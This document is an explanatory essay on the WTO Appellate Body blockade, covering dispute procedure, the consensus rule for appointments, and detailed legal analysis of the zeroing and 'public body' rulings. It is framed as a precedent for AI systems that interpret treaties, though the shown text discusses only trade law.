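# The WTO Appellate Body Blockade and What It Predicts for AI Systems That Interpret Treaties

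## How the WTO settles disputes and what its members delegated

Governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to negotiate rules on trade in goods, services and intellectual property, and to bring complaints when they think another government has broken those rules. It opened in 1995 and took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose members had settled their disputes largely by diplomacy. The WTO added a standing appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, with seven members, three of whom heard each case. For about 24 years, its interpretation of the WTO agreements was final for the governments in a dispute. In December 2019 it lost the ability to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

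The Appellate Body blockade matters beyond trade law because it shows in detail how states treat an interpreter to whom they have given the final say. Some writers now propose AI systems for this work. No state has given an AI system final authority over the meaning of a treaty, so any prediction about such a system has to rest on cases like this one, and depends heavily on exactly which powers the WTO's members delegated in 1995 and which they kept.

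### One dispute, from complaint to retaliation

Suppose one member puts an extra duty on steel from another, and the exporting member believes that the duty breaks a WTO agreement. Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), known as the Dispute Settlement Understanding or DSU, forbids the exporter to retaliate on its own judgement, or even to determine on its own that a breach has occurred. (The United States had threatened sanctions on its own judgement in the 1980s and early 1990s, which alarmed its trading partners.) The exporter has to ask for consultations, which are confidential talks between the two governments. The other government has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If the dispute is not settled within 60 days, the exporter may ask for a panel.

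A panel is an ad hoc tribunal, normally three people with a background in trade law or policy. Nationals of the disputing countries do not sit unless both sides agree. If the parties cannot agree on the members within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The panel takes written and oral argument, finds the facts and decides whether the steel duty conforms to the agreements. It shows the parties a draft and discusses their comments in the final report. The process should normally take six months, and nine at most.

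The report has no legal force until it is adopted by the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which all WTO members meet to run the dispute system. The DSB must adopt the report within 60 days of circulation unless every member present agrees to reject it or a party appeals. After an appeal, Article 16.4 bars the DSB from considering the report "until after completion of the appeal". The drafters assumed that appeals would be completed, which stopped being a safe assumption in 2019.

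Only the parties may appeal, and under Article 17.6 they can challenge the panel's legal conclusions but not its findings of fact. The three Appellate Body members hearing the case must address every legal issue the parties raise (Article 17.12), and they may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. They should generally finish within 60 days and must finish within 90 (Article 17.5). Under Article 17.14, the DSB then adopts their report and the parties must accept it unconditionally, unless the DSB decides by consensus within 30 days to reject it.

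If the steel duty turns out to break the rules, the importing member must bring it into conformity within a "reasonable period of time." If the parties cannot agree on that period, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline. Disputes over whether a revised duty complies go back to the original panel where possible. If the member has not complied by the end of the period, the two governments negotiate over compensation. After 20 days without a deal, the exporter may ask the DSB for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the other side's goods. The retaliation must match the harm in value and end once the offending measure is removed. The WTO itself imposes no fines. Under Article 25, two members can bypass most of this procedure by agreeing to binding arbitration under rules they choose.

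### The Appellate Body's mandate

Under Article 3.2 of the WTO's DSU, dispute settlement serves to preserve members' rights and obligations and "to clarify the existing provisions" of the agreements, using the customary rules of treaty interpretation in international law. But rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements, and Article 19.2 repeats this prohibition specifically for panels and the Appellate Body. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* summarises the American complaint as a charge that the Appellate Body added to members' obligations without their consent. In legal terms, this is an accusation that the Appellate Body broke the prohibition.

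Article 17.1 sets the number of Appellate Body members at seven. Under Article 17.2, the DSB appoints them for four years and may reappoint each once. Members must be recognised authorities in law and international trade and "unaffiliated with any government". Their individual opinions in a report are anonymous.

### Consensus to appoint, consensus to reject

Under the GATT, a panel report took full legal effect only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against it. Retaliation also required consensus, so the loser could block that too. *Negotiate or Litigate?* (Goldstein and Steinberg 2008) reports that governments filed 115 complaints in the 1980s, that 47 of these led to panel reports, and that losing governments fully complied with only about two-fifths of the rulings against them.

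The veto also had the more respectable use of giving each government a say over what the treaty meant. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (Steinberg 2004) mentions a 1986 panel report on a Canadian sales tax on gold coins. Canada rescinded the tax but still blocked the report, because it disagreed with the panel's findings on the most-favoured-nation principle (the duty to treat all trading partners alike). In 1988 the European Economic Community told other governments that a party with a veto was "both judge and jury in its own case", but that a party without one might be bound by obligations it had never accepted (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*).

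One proposal in the 1980s, "consensus minus two", would have left adoption to everyone except the two disputants. Some negotiators feared that the loser would find a friend to object on its behalf. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO, went further. The DSB now adopts a report unless there is a consensus against it, a rule trade lawyers call negative consensus. Since the winner would have to join that consensus, adoption is practically automatic. Adinolfi (2019) notes in *Procedural rules in WTO dispute settlement* that the negotiators treated automatic adoption and the new right of appeal as linked. Once a government could no longer veto a bad panel report, it wanted a way to appeal it.

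The reversal took away the loser's power to stop a ruling, but it does not seem to have made adjudicators much readier to find a breach. By Steinberg's figures, they found against at least one national measure in 82% of the 109 GATT panel reports adopted from 1980 through 1994 and in 89% of 152 final WTO reports in cases begun before 2001. The difference is not statistically significant, although the GATT figure leaves out reports that losing parties blocked.

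The DSB still appoints Appellate Body members under the older rule of consensus. Article 2.4 of the DSU makes consensus the default for DSB decisions, meaning, as a footnote explains, that no member present formally objects. The DSU makes exceptions for panels, reports and retaliation, but not for appointments to the Appellate Body.

| Decision | Rule | What one objecting member can do |
|---|---|---|
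| Set up a panel | Negative consensus | Delay it to the next meeting |
| Adopt a panel report | Negative consensus | Nothing, unless it is a party and appeals |
| Adopt an Appellate Body report | Negative consensus | Nothing |
| Authorise retaliation | Negative consensus | Nothing, though the target can have an arbitrator check the amount |
| Appoint or reappoint an Appellate Body member | Consensus | Prevent it |

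Negative consensus would have been an odd rule for appointments, since any one member could have forced its own candidate through. However, requiring consensus for appointments left a weak point. Article 17.2 provides that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but this apparent duty falls on the DSB as a whole, which can act only if nobody objects. The DSU has no fallback if a member does object. With seven seats and four-year terms, a term expires nearly twice a year on average. A member that objected to every appointment and reappointment would empty the Appellate Body within four years, and would probably bring it below the three people needed for a case before then.

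### The power to overrule an interpretation

The members kept some control over what the agreements mean. Article IX:2 of the Agreement Establishing the WTO gives the "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations to the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, the WTO's political bodies, in which all members sit. Adopting an interpretation takes a three-fourths majority of the whole membership and, for the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement. Members may not use this power to amend the agreements. Article 3.9 of the DSU preserves the power to interpret alongside the dispute system. On paper, this arrangement answered the European objection of 1988, because governments kept control of the law while tribunals decided individual disputes.

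Lamp, writing in April 2025, found that WTO members had never adopted an authoritative interpretation in the organization's thirty years, or taken any decision by a contested vote. He counts two formal proposals for such interpretations, one from the European Union about the dispute system and one from Korea about special treatment for developing countries. Neither was a reaction to a ruling. In December 2024 the United States suggested an interpretation of the clauses that let members depart from the rules for national security reasons.

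Part of the explanation is that the new power was harder to use than the old veto. A GATT member that disliked a panel's reading only had to object when the report came up for adoption. A WTO member has to start a separate procedure, draft a better reading, and win over three-quarters of the membership. In practice it needs every member's agreement, because the WTO decides by consensus rather than by voting. Trade bargaining adds to the difficulty, because members expect whoever wants a change to offer something in return. After a ruling, the winning government already has the interpretation it wants, so the losing government must offer concessions to recover a right that it thinks it had already secured through earlier bargaining.

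Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator in the Uruguay Round, told Lamp that the difficulty was intentional. He said the United States and some allies feared that developing countries would use their numbers to undo the agreements, so the drafters made sure that the provisions of Article IX "would not be usable". This is one participant's recollection, sent by email many years later, but the drafting history fits it. A draft of December 1991 gave the members authority to interpret, with majority voting as the default, and all the hurdles were added later. If Stoler is right, the United States helped to disable the means of overruling the Appellate Body's interpretations, to which it later objected more than any other country.

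Members do have a less formal route. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. Panels and the Appellate Body have recognised three such agreements. Two came from the 2001 ministerial meeting at Doha, where political pressure over developing countries' access to medicines was intense. The third was a decision on international standards by the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade. When the Appellate Body gave that decision interpretive weight, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna, members began withholding material and fighting over legal disclaimers for even the most harmless committee documents. A working group on anti-dumping practice stopped producing recommendations after years of drafting them, and held its last meeting in October 2015.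 Lamp concludes that the committees could work productively only while nobody thought that a judge would read the result. This finding weakens the hope that regular guidance from governments will keep an interpreter in line, because members held back guidance when they expected the interpreter to use it.

### Why an interpreter has to fill gaps

In the steel duty example, suppose the agreement sets out how to calculate the duty but omits one step. The importing member argues that it may therefore handle that step as it likes. The exporting member argues that a general requirement of fairness elsewhere in the agreement covers the step. Article 17.12 obliges the Appellate Body to address the issue, so it cannot decline to rule because the law is unclear. Either ruling gives the parties a new rule, because the text states neither the right the importer claims nor the obligation the exporter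 claims.

Scholars call this judicial lawmaking, which Goldstein and Steinberg define as a judicial body establishing new legal rules. They divide it into filling gaps, where no text directly addresses the question, and clarifying ambiguity, where a text has more than one possible reading. Steinberg concedes that the distinction may be fragile, and the term "gap-filling" can cover both.

A tribunal that presumed the defending government had no obligation wherever the text was silent would never add to anyone's duties, but it could still take away rights, which Article 3.2 also protects. If the negotiators meant the general requirement of fairness to cover the missing step, a presumption in the importer's favour would deprive the exporter of something it had bargained for, and the DSU forbids that just as plainly. The presumption would also be a rule of the tribunal's own making. Still, a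 tribunal has some choice about how far to go. Filling gaps cannot in itself be an abuse when a tribunal is obliged to decide, but a particular ruling may read the text poorly or more broadly than necessary. The charge of overreach therefore has to be tested ruling by ruling.

Some of the system's designers foresaw that interpreting the agreements could create law. Lamp quotes delegations in the 1980s noting the "law-creating element" in any choice between possible readings. Jane Bradley, who negotiated dispute settlement for the United States, told Steinberg that a few negotiators contemplated expansive lawmaking by the Appellate Body but that most trade ministers underestimated or dismissed the possibility. In 1995 Senator Robert Dole was already proposing an American commission to review some of its decisions.

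### Agent or trustee

One reason a government might accept outside rulings is that other governments value its promises more when it does not decide for itself whether it has kept them. Another is that a court can make decisions that would be unpopular at home. When Canada and the United States disputed their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine, both governments were glad to let the International Court of Justice draw a line that was bound to anger fishermen. *Agents or Trustees?* (Alter, 2008) uses that case to show why even powerful states find courts useful. It also draws the distinction between agents and trustees that much later argument about the Appellate Body depends on.

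Political scientists often describe delegation as a principal handing a task to an agent. The principal picks an agent who shares its views, expects the agent to do what it would have wanted, and can dismiss the agent, cut the budget or rewrite the mandate if disappointed. Lobbyists and customs brokers are examples. Alter defines a trustee as someone the principal selects for personal or professional reputation, who decides by their own best judgement or professional criteria, and who acts on behalf of a third party, the beneficiary. A trustee who always did what the principal wanted would be useless, because nobody else would trust the decisions. A ruling the principal dislikes therefore does not prove that the trustee has done the job badly.

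Alter treats agents and trustees as ends of a scale and places international courts towards the trustee end. The WTO's text supports her in part. Automatic adoption and the requirements of expertise and independence from governments fit a trustee. The short deadlines, the four-year term that members may decline to renew, and the ban on adding to or diminishing members' rights and obligations fit an agent. Americans and Europeans could thus both cite the DSU for quite different ideas of what the Appellate Body was for. Goldstein and Steinberg treat the members as principals throughout. They argue that states never formally delegated lawmaking power, and that governments merely began to behave as if they had, after writing rules too vague to apply without it.

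Alter predicts from this distinction that threats to dismiss judges or rewrite their mandate should have little effect on a trustee, partly because international principals are groups, and a disgruntled state has to persuade the others before it can punish anyone. She expects states to try to persuade the court, attack its reasoning in public, or keep cases away from it. Abolishing the office is a "nuclear option" that requires a collective decision and that nobody would want. Ginsburg (2005), in *International Judicial Lawmaking*, similarly reassures those who fear runaway courts that the preferences of states and other actors constrain what international judges can do with a text, provided those constraints are effective.

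The most direct of those constraints, overruling by the members, had never worked at the WTO. Well before the crisis, *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) warned that the neglect of political decision-making was strengthening the judges beyond what anyone had foreseen and threatening their legitimacy. Alter's prediction also assumed that states must act jointly to do away with a court. Rewriting the Appellate Body's mandate would have required joint action, but so did keeping it staffed. She was right that no single state could choose the judges, but any single state could stop the others from choosing them without anyone's agreement.

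## Zeroing: the dispute over a dumping calculation the text does not mention

The missing step in the steel duty example has a real counterpart. When a government calculates how far a foreign company has undercut its own home price, it compares many pairs of prices, and in some of them the export price is higher than the home price. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not explicitly state whether those comparisons should lower the total. The United States counted them as zero, a practice known as zeroing, and the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it from 2004 to 2016. Prusa and Vermulst (2009) described zeroing as the most litigated subject in the WTO's history.

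### How the calculation works

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its "normal value", usually the price of the same product in the exporter's home market. The margin of dumping is the amount by which the normal value exceeds the export price. If dumped imports injure a domestic industry, the importing government may charge an anti-dumping duty up to that margin.

Suppose the normal value is 100 and the exporter makes two sales in the United States, one at 90 and one at 110. The sale at 90 gives a margin of 10 and the sale at 110 gives minus 10. An authority that adds the two margins gets 0 and cannot charge a duty. An authority that zeroes replaces the minus 10 with 0, finds dumping of 10 on sales of 200, and can charge a duty of 5%.

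The commercial argument for zeroing is that an American producer who lost a customer to the sale at 90 is not helped when another customer pays 110. The argument against it is that this exporter charges the same average price at home and abroad, and that almost any exporter whose prices vary will make some sales below the average. Whether to zero can decide a case, because an authority must drop an investigation if the dumping margin is below 2%.

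Article 2.4.2 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement gives authorities three ways to compare prices. The average-to-average method compares an average normal value with the average price of "all comparable export transactions". The transaction-to-transaction method compares individual home sales with individual export sales. The average-to-transaction method compares an average normal value with each export price. Authorities may use this last method only in cases of "targeted dumping", where export prices differ significantly among purchasers, regions or periods and the authority explains why the other two methods cannot deal with the difference. Article 2.4 also requires a "fair comparison" between export price and normal value.

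### From bed linen to a general prohibition

The European Community was the first government to lose a case over zeroing, after it put duties on cotton bed linen from India. Its officials sorted the linen into models, averaged the prices within each model, and counted the dumping margin as zero for any model that sold for more in Europe than its normal value. In *EC – Bed Linen* (2001) the Appellate Body held that this broke Article 2.4.2, because zeroing a model leaves some of its sales prices not fully counted, so the authority does not compare "all" comparable export transactions. It added that such a comparison was not fair. European Sources Online's *WTO Appellate Body to adopt ruling on EU anti-dumping measures* (2001) reports that the European Commission promised to comply within weeks and pointed out that the United States and India used the same practices.

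Canada then challenged American duties on softwood lumber, which the US Department of Commerce had calculated in much the same way. In *US – Softwood Lumber V* (2004), the Appellate Body read "all comparable export transactions" together with "margins of dumping" and concluded that a margin must describe the "product as a whole" rather than a single model. It declined to say whether this also applied to the other two methods.

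Commerce recalculated the lumber duties with the transaction-to-transaction method and zeroed again. A panel accepted this, partly because the words "all comparable export transactions" appear only in the rule for average-to-average comparisons. The Appellate Body reversed the panel in August 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Appellate Body thought the plural "export prices" in the rule for transaction-to-transaction comparisons suggested that all the results should count. It also thought it "illogical" for the two normal methods to produce systematically different margins.

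By then the Appellate Body had also dealt with annual reviews. The United States collects a deposit when dumped goods arrive and later calculates the duty owed, importer by importer. In these reviews Commerce compared an average normal value with the price of each import and zeroed the negative results. With the sales at 90 and 110, the importer who paid 90 would owe 10 and the other importer nothing. In *US – Zeroing (EC)* (2006) the Appellate Body held that this violated Article 9.3, under which the duty may not exceed the margin of dumping. It held that the margin reflects the exporter's pricing as a whole, so in the example the United States would collect 10 on goods from an exporter whose margin was 0.

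*US – Zeroing (Japan)* (2007) extended these findings into a nearly general ban on zeroing. The panel had refused to follow the earlier rulings, complaining that the Appellate Body had first used "product as a whole" to help interpret one sentence and had then, without explanation, made the phrase a separate ground for banning zeroing. The Appellate Body reversed the panel and ruled against the American rule itself, both in reviews and in transaction-to-transaction comparisons in investigations. Prusa and Vermulst thought it overreached in finding a breach of the fair comparison requirement, and possibly in what it said about the exceptional method. For reviews, they would have preferred it to rely on Article 9.3 alone.

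A year later another panel declined to follow the Appellate Body, in a complaint by Mexico about US duties on stainless steel. The panel reasoned that because importers pay the duty, an authority may calculate a separate margin for each import. In *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)* (2008) the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning, repeated that dumping is something an exporter does, and rebuked the panel for departing from its settled rulings.

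The European Community next challenged the continued use of zeroing in 18 sets of duties. In *US – Continued Zeroing* (2009), the Appellate Body allowed it to challenge the ongoing practice without bringing a new case against each annual review. In an anonymous separate opinion, one of the three Appellate Body members hearing the appeal conceded that both sides had substantial arguments, but wrote that "there must be an end to every great debate" and that WTO members were entitled to rely on the answer the Appellate Body had given. This member also reasoned that dumping could not be defined both by exporter and by individual transaction.

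The debate lasted partly because of how the United States complied. According to *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*, an analysis of a later Brazilian complaint about orange juice, the United States read each ruling narrowly and kept zeroing wherever the circumstances differed slightly, which led to further cases at a high cost to the litigants. Commerce stopped zeroing in average-to-average investigations in 2007 but continued in annual reviews. Hoekman and Wauters's *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Anti-Dumping* reviews two Appellate Body reports from 2009 that found the United States out of compliance for this reason. In 2012 Commerce changed its practice in reviews too, but it kept zeroing for targeted dumping.

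### Targeted dumping and the panel that broke ranks

The American argument was strongest for targeted dumping, because without zeroing the exceptional method may make no difference. Let N be the normal value and P the price of each of n equal-sized export sales. The sum of N − P over all the sales is n times the difference between N and the average export price, which is also the total under the average-to-average method. So if every negative result counts in full, switching to the exceptional method does not change the total. Yet the negotiators presumably included the method because they expected it to catch dumping that averages conceal.

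The Appellate Body had at first replied that this equivalence was true only under certain assumptions, such as an unchanged average normal value. It gave a fuller answer in *US – Washing Machines* (2016), a Korean complaint about duties on large household washers. It held that the exceptional method applies only to sales within the pattern of unusually low prices. An authority leaves the exporter's other sales out of the comparison, but may not zero among the sales within the pattern, and must divide the result by the value of all the export sales. One of the three members hearing the appeal disagreed with part of the majority's reading of the exceptional method.

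Suppose the normal value is still 100 and an exporter makes two sales to one targeted buyer, at 75 and 105, and two sales to other buyers, at 110 each. Its sales total 400.

| Calculation | Dumping found | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average-to-average | 0 | 0% |
| Average-to-transaction, all sales, no zeroing | 25 − 5 − 10 − 10 = 0 | 0% |
| Average-to-transaction, targeted sales only, no zeroing | 25 − 5 = 20 | 5% |
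| Average-to-transaction with zeroing | 25 | 6.25% |

The ruling kept the ban on zeroing but still gave the exceptional method a distinct use, because that method yields a dumping margin of 5% where an average shows no dumping.

Canada relied on this ruling when it challenged a new round of American lumber duties in dispute DS534. Commerce had used a test it called differential pricing to decide when the exceptional method was available, and had then zeroed. In April 2019 the panel accepted Canada's objection to the way Commerce had identified a pattern, but departed from the Appellate Body and found that the exceptional method permits zeroing. Ross and Hartmann (2019), in *WTO Panel Issues Mixed Decision in Softwood Lumber Dispute*, singled out the panel's treatment of earlier rulings as non-precedential, a position the United States was then pressing in its demands for WTO reform. Canada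 appealed, and the United States answered in June 2019 with its *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (Office of the United States Trade Representative [USTR], 2019). The Appellate Body stopped working before it could rule, so the panel's report has no legal force, and *US – Washing Machines* is still the Appellate Body's most recent ruling on zeroing.

### Article 17.6(ii) and the permissible interpretation

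Anti-dumping disputes have their own standard of review. The first sentence of Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires panels to interpret the agreement by the customary rules of treaty interpretation. Under the second sentence, when a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must uphold a national authority's measure that rests on one of those interpretations, even if the panel prefers another.

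The United States thought this clause settled the matter. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) describes it as key to the acceptance of the rest of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The report quotes the American government telling Congress, when the agreement was new, that the drafters had deliberately worded many provisions to accommodate a variety of methods, and that panels would not be able to rewrite them under the guise of interpretation. Zeroing looks like the sort of practice the clause was meant to cover. Both the United States and the European Community zeroed before and after the negotiations, and each believed it was allowed to.

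This kind of deference had already protected zeroing in American courts, which for decades upheld an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Timken v. United States* (2004), a federal appeals court found the American anti-dumping statute ambiguous about zeroing and let the Commerce Department continue the practice.

The Appellate Body agreed that the customary rules could sometimes permit two readings. But it applied those rules first, and in every zeroing case it concluded that they did not permit the American reading. It explained this most fully in *US – Continued Zeroing*. It said the customary rules may produce a range of meanings, and a measure that rests on any meaning within the range must be upheld. But it said the rules cannot produce meanings that contradict one another. A reading that allowed zeroing contradicted the one the Appellate Body had reached, so it fell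 outside the range.

USTR calls this a non sequitur, and its argument on this point is much stronger. The clause matters only when a measure would be unlawful under one permissible reading and lawful under another. If a reading becomes impermissible because it contradicts the one the tribunal prefers, the clause can never save a measure.

A better defence of the Appellate Body relies on the order of the two sentences in Article 17.6(ii). Adjudicators must interpret the text before they defer, and if they find that it has only one meaning, there is no other reading to defer to. This defence works only if the text is clear enough, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in the separate opinion in *US – Continued Zeroing* that both sides had arguments of substance. How much doubt should trigger deference remained open, and arbitrators considered Article 17.6(ii) again in 2022 under a substitute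 appeals procedure.

### How "cogent reasons" became the test for departing from a ruling

International law has no general rule of binding precedent. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), one of its first rulings, the Appellate Body said that an adopted panel report does not bind later panels. It reasoned that WTO members have exclusive authority to adopt interpretations, so that authority could not exist elsewhere "by implication or inadvertence". But it also said that adopted reports create legitimate expectations and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. By 2004 it said it expected panels to follow its conclusions when the same issue came up again.

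The panel that heard Mexico's complaint about stainless steel openly declined to follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings on zeroing. In its 2008 ruling on the appeal, the Appellate Body cited Article 3.2 of the DSU, which describes the dispute system as central to providing "security and predictability" to world trade. It said this implied that a tribunal would resolve the same legal question the same way in a later case "absent cogent reasons", a phrase it did not define. It also noted that governments take its rulings into account when they write their trade laws, and that other international tribunals value consistency.

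USTR objects that Article 3.2 contains no instruction to panels, and that the Appellate Body relied on the word "implies" while ignoring its own 1996 warning against authority by implication. It also argues that the passage was unnecessary to the decision, because the Appellate Body never ruled on Mexico's separate claim that the panel had failed in its duty by departing from earlier rulings. The larger objection is that if later panels must follow the report, it binds members who took no part in the case, without their consent. An authoritative interpretation needs the participation of the whole membership, whereas a dispute report reflects the arguments of a few governments and is adopted by negative consensus.

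USTR accepts that panels may follow a ruling they find persuasive, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service cites commentators who think that "cogent reasons" only repeated what the Appellate Body had long said it expected, and that its rulings were precedents in practice but not in law. By USTR's count, the phrase appears in 4% of panel reports from 2008 to 2013 and 19% from 2014 to 2019, but a panel can cite it while agreeing with the earlier ruling on the merits. The zeroing cases are better evidence of pressure on panels. The panel in *US – Continued Zeroing* said that it had generally found the dissenting panels' reasoning persuasive, but it still followed the Appellate Body. In 2011 the panel in the orange juice case remarked that the Appellate Body's reports on zeroing "read loud and clear".

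One defence of following earlier rulings is that it treats complainants equally. Japan and Mexico objected to the same American practice under the same treaty. If each panel decided the question afresh, Mexican steel might face a duty that Japanese steel did not, only because different panelists heard the two cases. The Appellate Body could correct the difference on appeal, but the exporter would still face the duty in the meantime, and WTO remedies generally do not compensate for past harm. Governments would also have less reason to change their rules after losing if they could hope for a friendlier panel next time.

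These are good reasons for a tribunal to be consistent, but weaker reasons for treating its reading as settled when nobody else can correct it. A national legislature can change a statute after a court misreads it. The WTO's members had never used their power to override the Appellate Body, so an error on zeroing would last until the Appellate Body reversed its position. In a 2019 subsidy case, a dissenting member complained that "undue emphasis on 'precedent'" had "locked in a flawed interpretation". The dissent concerned a different phrase, but the same thing could have happened with zeroing.

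### Did the rulings go beyond the text?

The Appellate Body had some textual basis for prohibiting zeroing, so the charge that it invented the whole prohibition is too strong. For average-to-average comparisons, the treaty refers to "all comparable export transactions", and an authority that sets a product model's result to zero discards part of the information that "all" seems to require. USTR concedes that the panels it relies on made an exception for average-to-average comparisons in investigations. Although the agreement does not mention zeroing, it does not have to list every way of miscalculating a quantity it defines.

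The question is harder for transaction-to-transaction comparisons and annual reviews, where the United States has several good arguments. The agreement never uses the phrase "product as a whole". Elsewhere in the GATT, "product" can clearly mean a single shipment, since customs officers value goods and charge tariffs shipment by shipment. If "product" always meant all the shipments together, USTR argues, a government could charge more than its promised maximum tariff on some shipments as long as it charged less on others. The Anti-Dumping Agreement also recognises a system in which officials fix a normal value in advance and charge a duty on each import priced below it, with no credit for imports priced above it. This produces much the same result as zeroing in a review. USTR adds that the Appellate Body changed its reasoning. It first relied on the word "all" and later said that it did not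 need the word. It also first read "all comparable export transactions" as covering every model of a product, and later as covering only the sales within one model.

The best reply relies on the term "margin of dumping" rather than "product". The agreement tells authorities to determine a margin for each known exporter, and Article 9.3 caps the duty at that margin. If the margin describes an exporter's pricing, it would be odd for the same exporter to have a margin of 0 in the investigation and a positive one in the annual review, on identical sales. On this view, officials may charge duty on each import priced below a normal value fixed in advance, but the exporter's overall margin still limits how much they can keep. This reading is coherent and arguably the better one. Prusa and Vermulst's preference for Article 9.3 suggests that the Appellate Body could have reached its result in reviews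 on narrower grounds, which would have left it less to explain afterwards.

The rulings depart furthest from the treaty text on the exceptional method. Nothing in Article 2.4.2 says that an authority should compare only the targeted sales, without zeroing, and then divide by the value of all sales. The Appellate Body created that procedure to reconcile its earlier rulings with a provision that they risked leaving without effect.

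Article 17.6(ii) therefore matters most. Under it, the American reading had only to be permissible, not the best one. USTR counts five panels that disagreed with the Appellate Body on zeroing, and stresses their members' experience with trade remedies. Their disagreement cannot settle whether the reading was permissible. If every reading adopted by a panel were permissible, it would be pointless to appeal a panel's interpretation of the Anti-Dumping Agreement whenever the panel had upheld a duty. But repeated disagreement among people applying the same rules of interpretation is evidence of ambiguity, and the Appellate Body's stated test gave it no weight. The charge of overreach is therefore well founded in one respect for reviews, transaction-to-transaction comparisons and targeted dumping. The Appellate Body's interpretations were defensible, but the agreement required it to accept other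 defensible interpretations, and it did not.

Other governments had little desire for it to do so. In November 2007 the chairman of the WTO's negotiations on trade remedies circulated a draft that would have banned zeroing in average-to-average investigations but permitted it in reviews and transaction-to-transaction comparisons. Many members objected, and his next draft, in December 2008, recorded only that they remained sharply divided. The United States had asked the other members to restore a right it believed it had never given up, and they were content with the law as the Appellate Body had interpreted it.

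## "Public body" and "unforeseen developments": two disputed phrases

Unlike the zeroing dispute, which concerned a step that the treaty left out, two other disputes concerned phrases that the treaties contain. The WTO's Subsidies Agreement applies to support from a "public body" but does not define the term. Article XIX of the GATT, written in 1947, allows emergency protection against import surges that result from "unforeseen developments". The Safeguards Agreement of 1994, which sets out how governments may use that protection, does not mention unforeseen developments. In both disputes the Appellate Body chose the reading that made it harder for governments to defend extra duties on imports.

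### When a state-owned company counts as the state

A government that finds that subsidised imports are injuring its industry may charge a countervailing duty up to the amount of the subsidy. Under Article 1.1 of the Subsidies Agreement, a subsidy exists when a "financial contribution by a government or any public body", such as a grant, a loan or a supply of goods, gives the recipient a benefit. A private company's contribution counts only if a government or public body "entrusts or directs" the company to make it.

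Suppose a steelmaker that is 60% state-owned sells steel to a pipe manufacturer at 80 when the market price is 100, and the manufacturer exports the pipes. If the steelmaker is a public body, the importing government can treat the discount of 20 as a subsidy and offset it with a countervailing duty. If the steelmaker is a private body, the importing government can do so only if it proves that the state told the steelmaker to sell cheaply.

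The US Department of Commerce treated Chinese suppliers like this one as public bodies, mainly because the state owned most of their shares. China challenged the practice in *US – Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties (China)*, or DS379. The United States argued that a public body is any entity a government controls, and the panel agreed. In March 2011 the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel. It held that an entity is a public body only if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority", and that government control alone does not prove this.

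The ruling left several ways to prove that an entity has governmental authority. A statute may grant that authority, or a sustained practice of carrying out governmental functions may be evidence of it. Evidence that a government exercises "meaningful control" over the entity and its conduct may also support the inference, but a majority shareholding alone does not establish meaningful control, let alone governmental authority.

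| Who supplies the cheap steel or loan | Control test | Governmental authority test |
|---|---|---|
| Steelmaker, 60% state-owned, with no other evidence | Public body | Not shown to be a public body |
| Steelmaker, 60% state-owned, which officials use to carry out an industrial plan | Public body | Possibly a public body |
| State-owned bank that must by law lend in line with state policy | Public body | Probably a public body |
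| Private steelmaker that a ministry orders to sell cheaply | Private, but its sales still count | Private, but its sales still count |

The Appellate Body rejected Commerce's findings about the state-owned suppliers because Commerce had relied mainly on ownership. It accepted the findings about China's state-owned banks because Commerce had also gathered evidence that the banks had to follow government policy.

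### The case for each reading

USTR first argues that "public" can mean belonging to the community as a whole, according to the dictionary, so a company the community owns is a public body in an ordinary sense. It also argues that negotiators who wanted a test of authority could have written "governmental agency", and that an entity with the power to govern would already be part of the "government", making the words "public body" redundant. Its argument from purpose is stronger. If a ministry gives a manufacturer a grant, that is a financial contribution. If the ministry instead sets up a corporation, owns all its shares and has it pay the same grant, the manufacturer receives the same public money, and whether the corporation can also regulate people seems irrelevant. *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019), a post on the blog Regulating for Globalization, adds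 that a public body that sells goods must be a commercial enterprise, because otherwise it would not be selling goods.

The Appellate Body replied that dictionaries allow a broad range of meanings. It relied more on the structure of Article 1.1, which refers to governments and public bodies together as "government" and so suggests that they share some essential feature. The article also recognizes that either may direct a private company to perform functions normally vested in the government, which the Appellate Body thought only a body with authority could do. It found support in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which attribute a non-state entity's conduct to the state when the entity exercises governmental authority and do not treat ownership as decisive.

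The Appellate Body answered the worry that states would hide subsidies inside companies by saying that the rule on entrusted or directed private companies would still cover such subsidies. It feared that a broad definition of "public body" would let authorities skip proving entrustment or direction and call any entity with a government connection a public body.

Neither side's textual case is conclusive. The redundancy argument is weak because entities such as marketing boards may hold governmental powers without being part of a ministry. The Appellate Body's inference about directing private companies is also weak, since a list of things that governments or public bodies may do does not imply that every public body can do all of them. The control test fits the agreement's concern with public money better, while the authority test does more to keep the separate rule for private companies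 meaningful. The Subsidies Agreement has no counterpart to the Anti-Dumping Agreement's instruction to accept any permissible reading, so the Appellate Body had to choose one.

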